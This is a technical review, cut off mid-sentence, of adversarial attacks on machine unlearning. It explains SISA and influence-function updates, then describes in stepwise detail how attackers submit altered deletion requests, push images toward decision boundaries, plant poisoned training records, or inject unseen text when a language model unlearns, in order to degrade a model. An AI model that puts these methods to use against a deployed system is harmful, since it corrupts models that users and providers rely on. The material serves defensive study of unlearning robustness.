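# Adversarial attacks on machine unlearning: designs, computing cost and strength compared with influence-based methods

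## How machine unlearning works and where an attacker can intervene

Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen training records from a trained model. Most of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to erase their personal data, but erasing a database row achieves little if a model trained on it still reflects that data. Companies may also want to remove mislabelled images or copyrighted text. The simplest method is to train a new model without the records, but this takes about as much computation as the original training. It also requires the company to keep the whole training set, which privacy rules may not allow, as Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*. Researchers have therefore designed methods that need less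 computation, either by retraining a small part of the model or by editing its parameters directly.

Unlearning procedures act on requests from outside the company, so anyone who files a deletion request supplies part of the input to a program that changes the model for every later user. In an adversarial attack on machine unlearning, the attacker shapes the request, or the training data before it, so that unlearning damages the model. Some of these attacks use the same mathematics as the unlearning procedures, so this section explains the procedures first.

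### The retrained model as the standard

The records submitted for deletion form the forget set, and the training records that should keep their effect form the retain set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, describe an unlearning algorithm as a function that takes the trained model and the forget set and returns the unlearned model. The unlearned model is judged against the retrained model, which the provider would get by running the original training algorithm on the retain set alone.

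Training is random, so two runs on the same data take the records in different orders and end with different parameters. Comparing an unlearned model's parameters with those of a retrained model therefore can't show whether unlearning worked. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines success by the distribution of models: training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution as never training on it.

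Exact unlearning meets that condition, while approximate unlearning aims only to come close. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in a survey also called *Machine Unlearning*, describe exact methods as speeding up retraining and approximate methods as skipping it and altering the parameters directly. Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure is Forgetting?*, divide approximate methods into certified ones, which come with a formal guarantee, and empirical ones, which are supported only by test results.

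Exact unlearning guarantees deletion but not accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues concede that even full retraining can lose accuracy if the forget set is too large a share of the data or contains prototypical records that taught the model a great deal. An attacker who can arrange either condition could use an exact unlearning service to make the model less accurate.

### SISA: retraining one shard

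The best-known exact method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The provider randomly splits the training set into S disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, without exchanging gradients between models. It also divides each shard into R slices. Each model trains on its shard's first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the provider saves the parameters before adding each slice. The S models vote to classify a new input.

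When a deletion request arrives, the provider finds the shard and slice that hold the record, restores the parameters saved before training on that slice, and retrains from there without the record. The models for the other shards were not trained on the record, so they stay unchanged.

For a single request, sharding makes unlearning S times faster in expectation than retraining everything, and slicing adds a further factor of up to (R+1)/2. Bourtoule and colleagues report smaller gains for groups of requests. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the speed-up was 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class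 is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, because small shards leave each model with few examples per class. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy loss on such tasks to about two points.

Sharding saves less computation as the forget set spreads over more shards. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that deleting 150 records is enough to affect all 20 shards. On average, n records drawn at random fall in 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) shards, or about 8 shards for 10 records and 19 for 60. An attacker who knew which shard held each record could affect all 20 with only 20 deletion requests.

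According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the exact guarantee also requires that requesters do not look at the latest model before choosing the next record to delete. The paper extends deletion guarantees to requesters who do, called adaptive requesters, by drawing the shards independently of one another. SISA is still in use, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) builds on it to remove a whole class from an image classifier.

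### First-order updates

Approximate methods leave the training data aside, or nearly so, and compute a change to the parameters. Write θ for the parameters of the trained model, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on a record z, and F for the forget set. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against its gradient. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning rule, moves them the other way on the forget set:

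$$\theta_u = \theta + \eta \sum_{z \in F} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta)$$

Here θᵤ is the parameters of the unlearned model and η is a rate that the provider chooses. Huang and colleagues attack this rule and two variants of it. One variant also lowers the loss on the retain set, to protect accuracy there. The other keeps the model's output probabilities on the retain set close to what they were before unlearning. In their experiments, unlearning makes one pass over the forget set in batches of 128 records, so it takes a single step when the forget set has fewer than 128 records.

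Warnecke and colleagues give a more general first-order update, which can correct records as well as delete them. Let Z be the records to change and Z̃ their corrected versions, and write G(Z) for the gradients of the loss at θ, added up over the records in Z:

$$\theta_u = \theta - \tau \, \big( G(\tilde Z) - G(Z) \big)$$

The step lowers the loss on the corrected records and raises it on the old ones. For a deletion, Z̃ is empty, so the two minus signs cancel and the formula becomes gradient ascent with τ in place of η. The update takes little compute, since the gradient for one record takes time proportional to p, the number of parameters. Its weakness is that the formula doesn't fix the rate τ, so the provider has to calibrate it against some measure of whether the data have been removed.

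### Influence functions and second-order updates

An influence function supplies the missing step size. It is an old tool of robust statistics, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into wide use in machine learning. Suppose that the provider raises the weight of one record z in the training loss by a tiny amount ε and trains to the minimum again. The parameters shift at the rate

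$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta)$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The gradient gives the direction in which the record pulls. The Hessian records how steeply the total loss rises when the parameters move, or, as Koh and Liang put it, how much the other training points resist. Multiplying by its inverse shortens the step where the data hold the parameters firmly and lengthens it where they do not.

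Deleting a record means lowering its weight from one to zero. If the training loss is a sum over records, extending the straight-line estimate over that whole distance gives the second-order update for a forget set:

$$\theta_u = \theta + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in F} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta)$$

Warnecke and colleagues use the same form for corrections, replacing the sum of gradients with the difference of gradients from their first-order update. This method has no rate to calibrate, but it requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian. Strict convexity guarantees that the Hessian is invertible, and deep networks lack that guarantee. Koh and Liang add a damping term to work around this, but the estimates still lose accuracy in deep networks.

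A close relative takes the Hessian over the retain set only. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, derive it as one step of Newton's method. At the trained parameters the gradient of the full loss is zero, so the gradient of the retain-set loss equals minus the gradient of the forget-set loss. A Newton step on the retain-set loss divides that gradient by the retain-set curvature:

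$$\theta_u = \theta + H_{\text{retain}}^{-1} \sum_{z \in F} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta)$$

For least-squares regression, this step gives exactly the retrained model because the loss is quadratic. For other convex losses, it leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues hide this error by adding random noise during training, and they call the resulting guarantee certified removal.

### Deleting one number out of five

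A one-parameter model shows how the updates differ. It fits a value θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising half the squared error, summed over the five. The best value is their mean, 4. If someone asks for 10 to be deleted, retraining gives the mean of the remaining four numbers, 2.5.

The gradient of the loss on a number x is θ − x, so at θ = 4 the record 10 has gradient −6. Each number adds 1 to the Hessian (here, the second derivative), so the Hessian is 5 on the full data and 4 on the retain set.

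| Procedure | Calculation | Unlearned value |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without 10 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 | 2.5 |
| First-order update, rate 0.1 | 4 + 0.1 × (−6) | 3.4 |
| Influence estimate, full-data Hessian | 4 + (−6) / 5 | 2.8 |
| Newton step, retain-set Hessian | 4 + (−6) / 4 | 2.5 |

The first-order update stops short of 2.5 because its rate of 0.1 was chosen arbitrarily. A rate of 0.25 would have reached 2.5, and 0.25 is the inverse of the retain-set Hessian, which the Newton step computes. Repeating the smaller step doesn't solve the problem, because gradient ascent doesn't settle at 2.5. A second step at rate 0.1 gives 2.74, a third gives 2.01 and a fourth 1.22, and the steps grow as the value moves away from 10. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, call this danger "over-forgetting" and add a correction from the gradients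 of the remaining data.

The influence estimate errs for a different reason. It uses the curvature of the loss over all five records, although only four will remain. In this model, deleting k of n records using the full-data Hessian moves the value by (n − k)/n of the correct distance. The estimate therefore falls short by a fifth when one record in five is deleted, but the shortfall is negligible for one in 55,000. Koh and Liang tested single deletions on a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after retraining. The error becomes large again when the forget set is a large share of the data, which an attacker may be able to arrange.

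In this example, the update is more accurate for a correction than for a deletion. Changing 10 to 9 leaves the number of records at five and the Hessian unchanged, so the full-data update gives 4 − 1/5 = 3.8, the true new mean.

### The Hessian without the matrix

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of p, so the formulas above can be used directly only on small models. Huang and colleagues attack a ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At four bytes an entry, the classifier's gradient takes 44 megabytes, while its Hessian would have 121 trillion entries and take about 500 terabytes. Warnecke and colleagues store the Hessian of a linear model with about 2,000 parameters, which takes only 16 megabytes, and unlearn features in under a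 second.

The update is practical for larger models because it needs only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, not the Hessian itself. This product can be approximated using Hessian-vector products, Hv. One way to compute Hv is to take the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiate the result. Each pass handles vectors of length p, so the full matrix is never formed. A tutorial on ICLR Blogposts, a machine learning conference's site, explains that this takes computation of the same order as a gradient. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) gives the time and memory required as proportional to b × p for a batch of b records.

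The conjugate gradient method computes H⁻¹v by finding the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, using one Hessian-vector product per iteration. An exact answer can take p iterations, but *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) notes that in practice users stop far earlier and get close enough. Each iteration still passes over the full training set.

A sampling method known as LiSSA avoids the full passes. It starts from v and applies the rule

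$$x_j = v + (I - H)\, x_{j-1}$$

with a fresh estimate of H from one random record, or a small batch, at every step. To see why it works, take a Hessian that is the single number 0.5, and v = 1. The right answer is 1/0.5 = 2, and the rule produces 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The rule needs a Hessian no larger than 1, which the user can always arrange by scaling down the loss.

On the handwritten digits, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps ten times and averaged the results. This took 50,000 products on single records, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set, so the computation was roughly equal to one pass over the data. Warnecke and colleagues report that a second-order update took under 30 seconds on a recurrent language model with 3.3 million parameters. Second-order methods therefore need perhaps hundreds or thousands of times more computation than a single gradient step, depending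 on the number of iterations, but can still need far less than training.

### Four points of entry

The most direct attack is to request deletion of records that the model never saw. Unlearning algorithms assume that the forget set is part of the training set, and Huang and colleagues observe that researchers rarely examine what happens when this assumption fails. Their attacker takes between ten and a hundred training images, alters the pixels, and submits the altered images for deletion. Gradient ascent then increases the model's loss on these altered images, even though the model was never trained on them.

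An attacker can also request a bounded correction to a record if the update rule accepts a pair of old and new versions. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning Attacks* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who poses as an ordinary user, complains of noise in the data or cites privacy, and asks the provider to replace a record x with x − δ. The largest change to any one entry of x, called the L∞ norm of δ, may not exceed a fixed perturbation limit. Within that limit, the attacker looks for corrections that make the unlearned model label a chosen picture of a bird as a dog.

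An attacker can damage a model without forging any data, by choosing which genuine training records to have deleted. The law may oblige the provider to honour the request. Qian and colleagues note that their method also works for removing whole records. Exact unlearning does not prevent this attack, because retraining without the chosen records produces the damaged model the attacker wants.

The fourth opening comes before training, when an attacker who contributes data can plant records to delete later. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, call attacks that use such preparation "preconditioned" and those that don't "direct". Usually the attacker contributes poisoned records along with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then requests deletion of the cancelling records. Here too,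 the attack needs only a faithful deletion, which leaves a model trained on the poisoned records.

An attacker who alters the records in a deletion request only needs to be able to submit one, while an attacker who plants training data must also be able to influence data collection. The survey distinguishes the roles of contributing data, requesting deletion and using the model, and notes that an attacker who holds several of them is generally more dangerous. An ordinary customer of a service that trains on customer data may hold all three.

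### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

The least targeted goal is to lower the model's accuracy on everything. The useful measure for this is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy after an ordinary deletion minus accuracy after a malicious deletion of the same size. The subtraction excludes the harm that any deletion causes. Huang and colleagues use this measure and report the largest drop over a search of attack settings, so their figures describe a tuned attack. Shafi K. P. and colleagues instead define accuracy drop as the relative change in accuracy from before unlearning to after it, so readers comparing published drops need to check which definition each paper uses.

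Attackers with a narrower aim want a targeted error on inputs they choose, such as a stop sign that the model no longer recognises. The attack success rate is the share of these inputs that the unlearned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. A backdoor is a targeted error that occurs only when a trigger pattern appears in the input. The model then gives the attacker's label, but it still classifies clean inputs correctly. An attacker may also aim only to weaken the model's robustness, so that smaller perturbations fool it at test time while its accuracy on ordinary inputs stays largely unchanged.

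The remaining goal is to make the provider use more computation for each deletion, for example by planting records that force a full retraining sooner. An attacker with this goal cares little about the quality of the unlearned model. In a privacy attack, someone compares the model before and after a deletion to learn about the deleted record. This exploits the same deletion service but does not damage the model.

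The attacker's access to the model determines which methods they can use. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker can only query the model, but papers make different assumptions about what those queries return and what else the attacker knows. In Qian and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters, so they train a surrogate model, compute the malicious request on it and hope that the request transfers to the hidden model. The black-box attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* has more access. They can obtain the model's loss on chosen examples and, in the basic setting, also know the unlearning algorithm and hold some of the training data. Their search uses the loss after unlearning, so each query requires a run of the unlearning procedure. An attacker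 doesn't have this access if the provider never lets users try out a deletion and inspect the result.

Both providers and attackers can use influence functions. A provider uses them to unlearn data, through the second-order update. An attacker uses them to plan, multiplying the same inverse Hessian by the gradient of the loss on a target input to estimate how deleting or altering any given training record would change the prediction on that target. Koh and Liang used this method in 2017 to make small changes to training images that flipped a network's predictions. The comparison of computing requirements therefore covers both uses, and the provider and attacker may need different amounts of computation. A provider that runs plain gradient ascent computes no second derivatives, but a white-box attacker who wants to know how changing a pixel in the forget set will affect the unlearned model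 has to differentiate through that gradient step, which requires Hessian-vector products.

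## Submitting altered records for deletion

Unlearning assumes that every record in a deletion request was in the training set. If the submitted records were not, there is nothing to remove and the provider should end up with the original model. A gradient-based unlearner still moves the parameters along the gradient of each submitted record.

In the model fitted to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, deleting 10 with the Newton step moved the estimate from 4 to the correct 2.5. If the owner of the 10 submits 16 instead, the gradient on the submitted record is 4 − 16 = −12, and the Newton step gives 4 + (−12)/4 = 1.0. The loss on the four retained numbers is then 7, compared with 2.5 after the correct deletion. The Newton step is exact in this model when the submitted record is genuine, but that does not protect the model against altered records.

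The harm done by submitting 16 instead of the genuine 10 depends on the update rule. With a first-order update at rate 0.1, submitting 16 gives 4 + 0.1 × (−12) = 2.8, which is closer to the correct 2.5 than the 3.4 that results from submitting 10. To be sure of doing harm, an attacker therefore has to work out how the unlearned model responds to changes in the submitted record.

The attack also requires the provider to compute with the submitted contents. If the provider instead uses its own stored copy of the customer's record, the 16 never enters the formula, and the attacker can only choose which genuine records to delete. Some providers may have no stored copy. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, consider a company that runs a model on a cloud server for paying users. The server holds a test set but, for privacy reasons, no training data, so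 it has to rely on the data a user uploads with a deletion request.

### The gradient through one gradient-ascent step

Let xᵢ be the contents of the i-th submitted record, for example the pixels of an image, and keep its label fixed. Gradient ascent adds η times the summed gradients on these records to θ, which gives θᵤ. The attacker wants the loss on the retain set, L_R, to be high at θᵤ. Changing xᵢ affects L_R only by changing that record's own gradient, so the chain rule gives

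$$\nabla_{x_i} L_R(\theta_u) = \eta \, \big[ \nabla_{x_i} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, \theta) \big]^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_R(\theta_u)$$

This is the gradient through unlearning. The bracket contains the mixed second derivatives of the loss on the submitted record, which measure how much the gradient for each parameter changes when one pixel changes. The last factor is the gradient of the retain loss at the unlearned parameters. The formula has no inverse Hessian because training has finished and the starting parameters θ don't depend on what the attacker submits.

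For a ResNet-18 and one CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the bracket would have about 34 billion entries. The attacker can avoid building it, just as with the Hessian:

1. Take the gradient-ascent step and compute the gradient of the retain loss at θᵤ. Call this vector r and hold it fixed.
2. Go back to the original parameters θ and take the dot product of r with the gradient of the loss on xᵢ. The result is a single number.
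3. Differentiate that number with respect to the pixels and multiply by η.

This takes about as much computation as a Hessian-vector product. If the provider takes several ascent steps, the attacker backpropagates through them, which adds one Hessian-vector product for each extra step.

In the five-number model with rate 0.1, deleting the genuine 10 gives θᵤ = 3.4. The mixed second derivative is −1, and the gradient of the retain loss is 4 × (3.4 − 2.5) = 3.6, so the gradient through unlearning is 0.1 × (−1) × 3.6 = −0.36. Because this gradient is negative, submitting a number smaller than 10 increases the retain loss. For instance, submitting −8 moves the model to 5.2, which is further from 2.5 than the original 4.

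### The white-box attack

Huang and colleagues use this derivative to construct an attack. With white-box access, the attacker starts from genuine training images, runs the unlearning step on a copy of the model and measures the copy's loss on retained images. The attacker then shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this loss, and repeats the procedure up to 5,000 times. The labels stay the same. To keep the changes hard to see, the attacker can also set a perturbation limit and pull the images back within it after every step.

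The experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet. The forget sets contain 10, 20, 50 or 100 images, and the researchers draw five random sets of each size. They test plain gradient ascent and the two variants that add a term to protect the retain set. They tune the unlearning so that ordinary requests do little harm. After an ordinary deletion of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the model still classified 99.4% of retained images and 88.3% of test images correctly.

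The altered requests sharply reduced the accuracy of both models. In one CIFAR-10 example, accuracy on the retain set was 99.44% after an ordinary deletion and 4.32% after deletion of altered versions of the same images. For ImageNet the figures were 96.41% and 0.04%. Test accuracy fell as low as 0.4% on ImageNet and 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. An attack on CIFAR-10 took just over a minute on one graphics processor.

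A white-box attacker can also concentrate the damage on one class by computing the loss on that class alone. Accuracy on the chosen CIFAR-10 class fell by 17.1 points (cars, 20 altered images) to 93.6 points (cats, 50 altered images), with the drop on the other classes held under 10 points. The attack did not depend on large changes to the images. With 100 images and a perturbation limit of 10 in the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), accuracy on the retain set fell by 84.1 points, compared with 92.8 without a limit, and most of the checks the researchers tried failed to detect the attack.

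### The black-box attack

A black-box attacker can't differentiate through the model, but can estimate the same gradient from trial deletions. The attacker adds a small random change Δ to the images, requests a trial deletion and records the retain loss, then does the same with −Δ. Half the difference between the two losses, multiplied by Δ, estimates the gradient along that direction. The attacker moves the images by this estimate and repeats the process with a new Δ.

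This method gives the same derivative for the five-number model. With a rate of 0.1, submitting 11 gives θᵤ = 3.3 and a retain loss of 3.78, while submitting 9 gives θᵤ = 3.5 and a retain loss of 4.5. Half the difference in loss is −0.36. One pair of trials is enough when only one number is altered, but ten CIFAR-10 images contain 30,720 pixel values and a hundred contain 307,200, and each pair tests only one direction of change in those values.

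Huang and colleagues test several candidate changes and keep those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, the search skips a candidate's update for that round if neither the step Δ nor its reverse, −Δ, raises the loss. This happened too often on ImageNet, so the researchers let the search continue and averaged several random directions for each estimate. A run with one candidate, five directions and 1,000 steps needs at least 10,000 trial deletions, each starting from the original model, and few providers would allow a customer to run that many.

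The table gives accuracy drops on the retain set, in percentage points. The white-box columns are for gradient ascent with the term that lowers the retain loss. The surrogate column is for altered images that the researchers computed on their own model and then submitted to a different one. Cells with two figures give the maximum and the mean over the forget sets.

| Forget set | White-box, CIFAR-10 (maximum) | White-box, ImageNet (maximum) | Black-box, CIFAR-10 | Black-box, ImageNet | Surrogate, CIFAR-10 |
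|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.9 | 94.0 | 42.1 / 39.0 | 80.3 / 69.0 | 68.0 / 48.4 |
| 20 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 35.0 / 27.0 | 92.8 / 59.5 | 37.4 / 29.4 |
| 50 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 20.3 / 15.6 | 94.6 / 55.8 | 14.2 / 11.6 |
| 100 | 89.3 | 96.7 | 15.3 / 11.9 | 56.0 / 26.4 | 3.9 / 3.6 |

The white-box attack is about equally strong at every forget-set size, while the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 weakens steadily as the set grows. On ImageNet, the maximum drop is a poor guide to a typical attempt. With 20 images, the mean drop was 59.5 points and the standard deviation was 42.9, so the attack ruined the model for some draws of the forget set and did far less damage for others.

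These black-box figures conflict with the paper's headline claim. The abstract reports that the attack reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.5%, and the preprint's text mentions a drop of up to 89.6 points on the retain set. But the largest CIFAR-10 drops in the preprint's table are 42.1 points on the retain set and 38.0 on held-out images, which would leave test accuracy near 50%. The abstract of the ICLR 2025 version repeats the 8.5%. Unless the authors explain the difference, the table's lower figures are the better basis for judging the attack on CIFAR-10, because the table breaks the results down by size and gives means as well as maxima.

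### Attacks prepared with less knowledge

An attacker who can't run trial deletions may still be able to train a surrogate model, and for small requests this may work at least as well. The researchers trained their own ResNet-18 for 50 epochs, used it to compute altered images, and submitted these to a CIFAR-10 model from a public unlearning competition without knowing the model's training details. With 10 images, the mean drop was 48.4 points, compared with 39.0 for the black-box search. With 50 or 100 images, the surrogate did worse than the search.

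An attacker may also not know which unlearning algorithm the provider runs. Huang and colleagues prepared white-box attacks with 20 images against each of their three algorithms and submitted them to the other two. The maximum drops were between 91.3 and 94.2 points, almost the same as when the attacker knew the algorithm.

This is a weaker test of transfer than it looks, because the three algorithms hardly differ on small requests. All the forget sets are small enough for unlearning to take a single step from the trained parameters. At that point, the term that keeps outputs close to the original ones has zero gradient, since the outputs haven't changed yet. The term that lowers the retain loss has a gradient near zero, because training has already minimised that loss. Each algorithm is therefore left with plain gradient ascent. Transfer to a different kind of unlearner can fail, as in the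 five-number model, where 16 harms the Newton step but improves the first-order update.

The attacker doesn't need to own a training record. Starting the black-box search from images of random pixels caused drops of 67.1 points with 10 images and 20.9 with 100. Starting from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, caused drops of 30.7 and 8.6 points for the same numbers of images. Random pixels did more damage for every number of images than genuine training images did in the main black-box experiment. The random-pixel images are also easy to recognise as forgeries, and the researchers expect simple checks to catch both these and the CIFAR-100 images.

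### A theorem for linear classifiers

Huang and colleagues also prove that small alterations can reverse a simple linear classifier. Each record x is a random vector with d entries, scaled so that its length is close to 1, and its label y is +1 or −1. Training adds up the records multiplied by their labels:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The model labels a record by the sign of its dot product with w. When d is very large compared with n, any two records are almost perpendicular. The dot product of a training record with w, multiplied by the record's label, is then close to 1, because the record's own term contributes about 1 and the other terms contribute almost nothing. The model therefore classifies every training record correctly. To delete a record x with label y, the provider subtracts yx from w, which gives exactly the model trained without that record.

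The attacker shifts each submitted record by a distance ε along w if its label is +1, and the same distance the opposite way if its label is −1. When the provider subtracts a shifted record, it also subtracts a piece of w with length ε. After m altered deletions the model is

$$w' = \Big( 1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\lVert w \rVert} \Big) w - \sum_{i \in F} y_i x_i$$

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With 100 training records, w is a sum of 100 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its length is about √100 = 10. If the perturbation limit is 0.5, each altered record removes an extra 5% of w. After 20 altered records the coefficient of w is zero, after 21 it is −0.05 and after 25 it is −0.25. Once the coefficient is clearly negative, the model misclassifies every retained record. An ordinary deletion of the same 21 records leaves every retained record correctly classified. The attacker needs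 to know w and the forget set, but nothing about the retained records.

The last step of the published proof has a small error. It states that the unlearned model equals w times a negative number, but the model also includes the sum over the forget set, which doesn't point along w. The conclusion still holds because that sum is almost perpendicular to every retained record. It therefore changes their scores only slightly, and the attacker compensates by submitting slightly more than 20 records.

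The linear setting differs greatly from the experiments. A shift of 0.5 is half the length of a record, and 21 records are a fifth of the training set. The theorem also requires n to be smaller than √(d / log(d/β)), where β is the permitted probability of failure. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, a β of 1% would limit the training set to 15 records, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The researchers acknowledge that a classifier trained on so few records for its dimension can't be accurate on new data, so the attack reverses a model that has only memorised its training set.

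The theorem also relies on many small shifts adding up, whereas the unlearning algorithms in the experiments average the gradient over the forget set. A hundred altered images therefore change the model no more than ten equally potent ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that neural networks are vulnerable instead because a small change in pixels can cause a large change in the gradient.

### Over-unlearning with ordinary queries

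Hu and colleagues study an attacker who, like any customer, can query the model only by submitting an image and reading the predicted probability of each class. The attacker contributed some training images of one class and may request their deletion, but never sees the result of a trial deletion. They call the harm over-unlearning, which occurs when accuracy on a class falls further after a manipulated deletion than after an ordinary deletion of the same images. Most experiments use a VGG network, an older type of image classifier. The server unlearns with the gradient-based update of Warnecke and colleagues, using images of random noise as the corrected versions of the images to be deleted.

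The simplest attack blends each image with one from another class, so that the server unlearns some of both. Deleting 400 aeroplane images, each blended equally with a cat image, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on cats by 1.4 points more than an ordinary deletion did. With 2,000 images, the difference was 8.1 points. Blending had no effect on CIFAR-100 or on STL-10, a small collection of larger photographs. Even on CIFAR-10, a weaker blend of 2,000 aeroplanes with birds, horses or ships changed accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points.

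The stronger attack moves each image towards the decision boundary, where the model gives two classes equal probability. Hu and colleagues reason that such images carry more information. A more concrete explanation is that the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the network's raw class scores equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). In a model with two classes, each entry of this gradient is 0.01 in size when the right class gets a probability of 99%, and 0.5 at the boundary, where it gets 50%. Other things being equal, unlearning an image at the boundary therefore moves the model about 50 times as far as unlearning a well-fitted one.

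To find the decision boundary, the attacker runs a standard search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier err. The search minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls as the model comes closer to choosing a wrong class. It estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and querying the model after each change. As the search alters the image, the predicted label eventually flips. In Pushing-I, the attacker submits the last version before the flip, and in Pushing-II, the first version after it.

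The paper limits perturbations to an L2 norm of 20 and reports that the altered images look almost the same as the originals, with a mean structural similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means identical. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit would allow every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.36, which anyone could see. The actual changes were presumably much smaller, or the limit refers to another pixel scale.

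The next table shows accuracy over all classes, in per cent.

| Images deleted | Ordinary deletion | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 79.3 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 78.7 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| STL-10, 40 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| STL-10, 200 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

Most of the harm falls on the attacker's own class, which the overall figures don't show. After an ordinary deletion of 400 aeroplane images, the CIFAR-10 model recognised 81.7% of aeroplanes in the test set. After a manipulated deletion of the same size, it recognised about 29.5%, and with 2,000 images only about 2%. With 400 images, the loss on aeroplanes accounts for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy. With 2,000, it accounts for about 7 of the 12 points lost, so other classes are also affected. A provider that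 monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss the smaller attack.

An attacker can also partly control which wrong label the model gives by moving every image towards the same class. The original model correctly identified 878 test images of aeroplanes. After an ordinary deletion of 2,000 images, it labelled 5 of them as cats. When the attacker had moved the deleted images towards the cat class, it labelled 378 as cats with Pushing-I (an attack success rate of 43%) and 247 with Pushing-II (28%). With only 400 deleted images, neither variant made the model label more than 25 aeroplanes as cats.

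The results vary with the network. On a ResNet, deleting 400 altered images lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with Pushing-I and 1.1 with Pushing-II, less than half the drops on VGG. Hu and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be more vulnerable, since their VGG was more accurate than their ResNet. But in their test of depth, a VGG with five blocks of layers was less accurate than one with three (73.3% against 79.3% after an ordinary deletion), yet it lost more accuracy to the attack (about 7.7 points against 5.7).

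The boundary attack is much weaker than the attack of Huang and colleagues, who caused a mean drop of 48 points on CIFAR-10 with 10 images from a surrogate. The two papers use different networks and unlearners, so the attack methods may not explain the whole gap. Some gap is still to be expected, because the boundary search looks for images that will change the model a lot, without calculating whether the change raises the loss on the retain set. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists three other weaknesses of existing attacks: their targets are fixed in advance, they are inefficient when the attacker has many requests to prepare, and they are unstable because neural-network losses aren't convex.

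### Unseen records in language models

The attacks above all target image classifiers, but unseen records also cause damage when a language model unlearns by gradient ascent. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines requests that combine text the model has memorised with text it has never seen. To a first approximation, one ascent step changes the retain loss by

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta \, \big( g_{\text{seen}} \cdot g_R + g_{\text{unseen}} \cdot g_R \big)$$

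where g_R is the gradient of the retain loss and the other two are the gradients on the memorised and unseen text. The paper tracks both products over successive steps and finds the second far larger. The unseen text contributes almost nothing to forgetting and causes most of the damage to the model's other abilities. No attacker had optimised this text. One who did would search for text that makes the second product as large as possible.

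Repeated requests add to the harm. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that an attacker can degrade a model by poisoning the unlearning data. It also calculates that if each request removes 3% of a model's remaining usefulness, 20 requests remove about 45%. This compounding would help an attacker who spreads altered records over many small requests, each too mild to attract attention.

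## Planning an attack with influence functions and Hessian approximations

When a provider unlearns by gradient ascent, an attacker can differentiate through the update with little computation. If the provider uses a second-order update, the attacker has to apply the provider's inverse Hessian again every time the submitted records change to predict the result exactly. This takes far more computation, and experiments so far do not show that exact prediction makes an attack stronger.

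### Corrections that change a chosen label

In the correction attack of Qian and colleagues, the attacker has P training records xₚ replaced with xₚ − δₚ, under the same labels and with a perturbation limit ε on every entry of δₚ. Most of the experiments set ε to 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of a digital image. The attacker also chooses S test inputs xₛ and a wrong label yₛ for each, and looks for the corrections that flip as many of them as possible:

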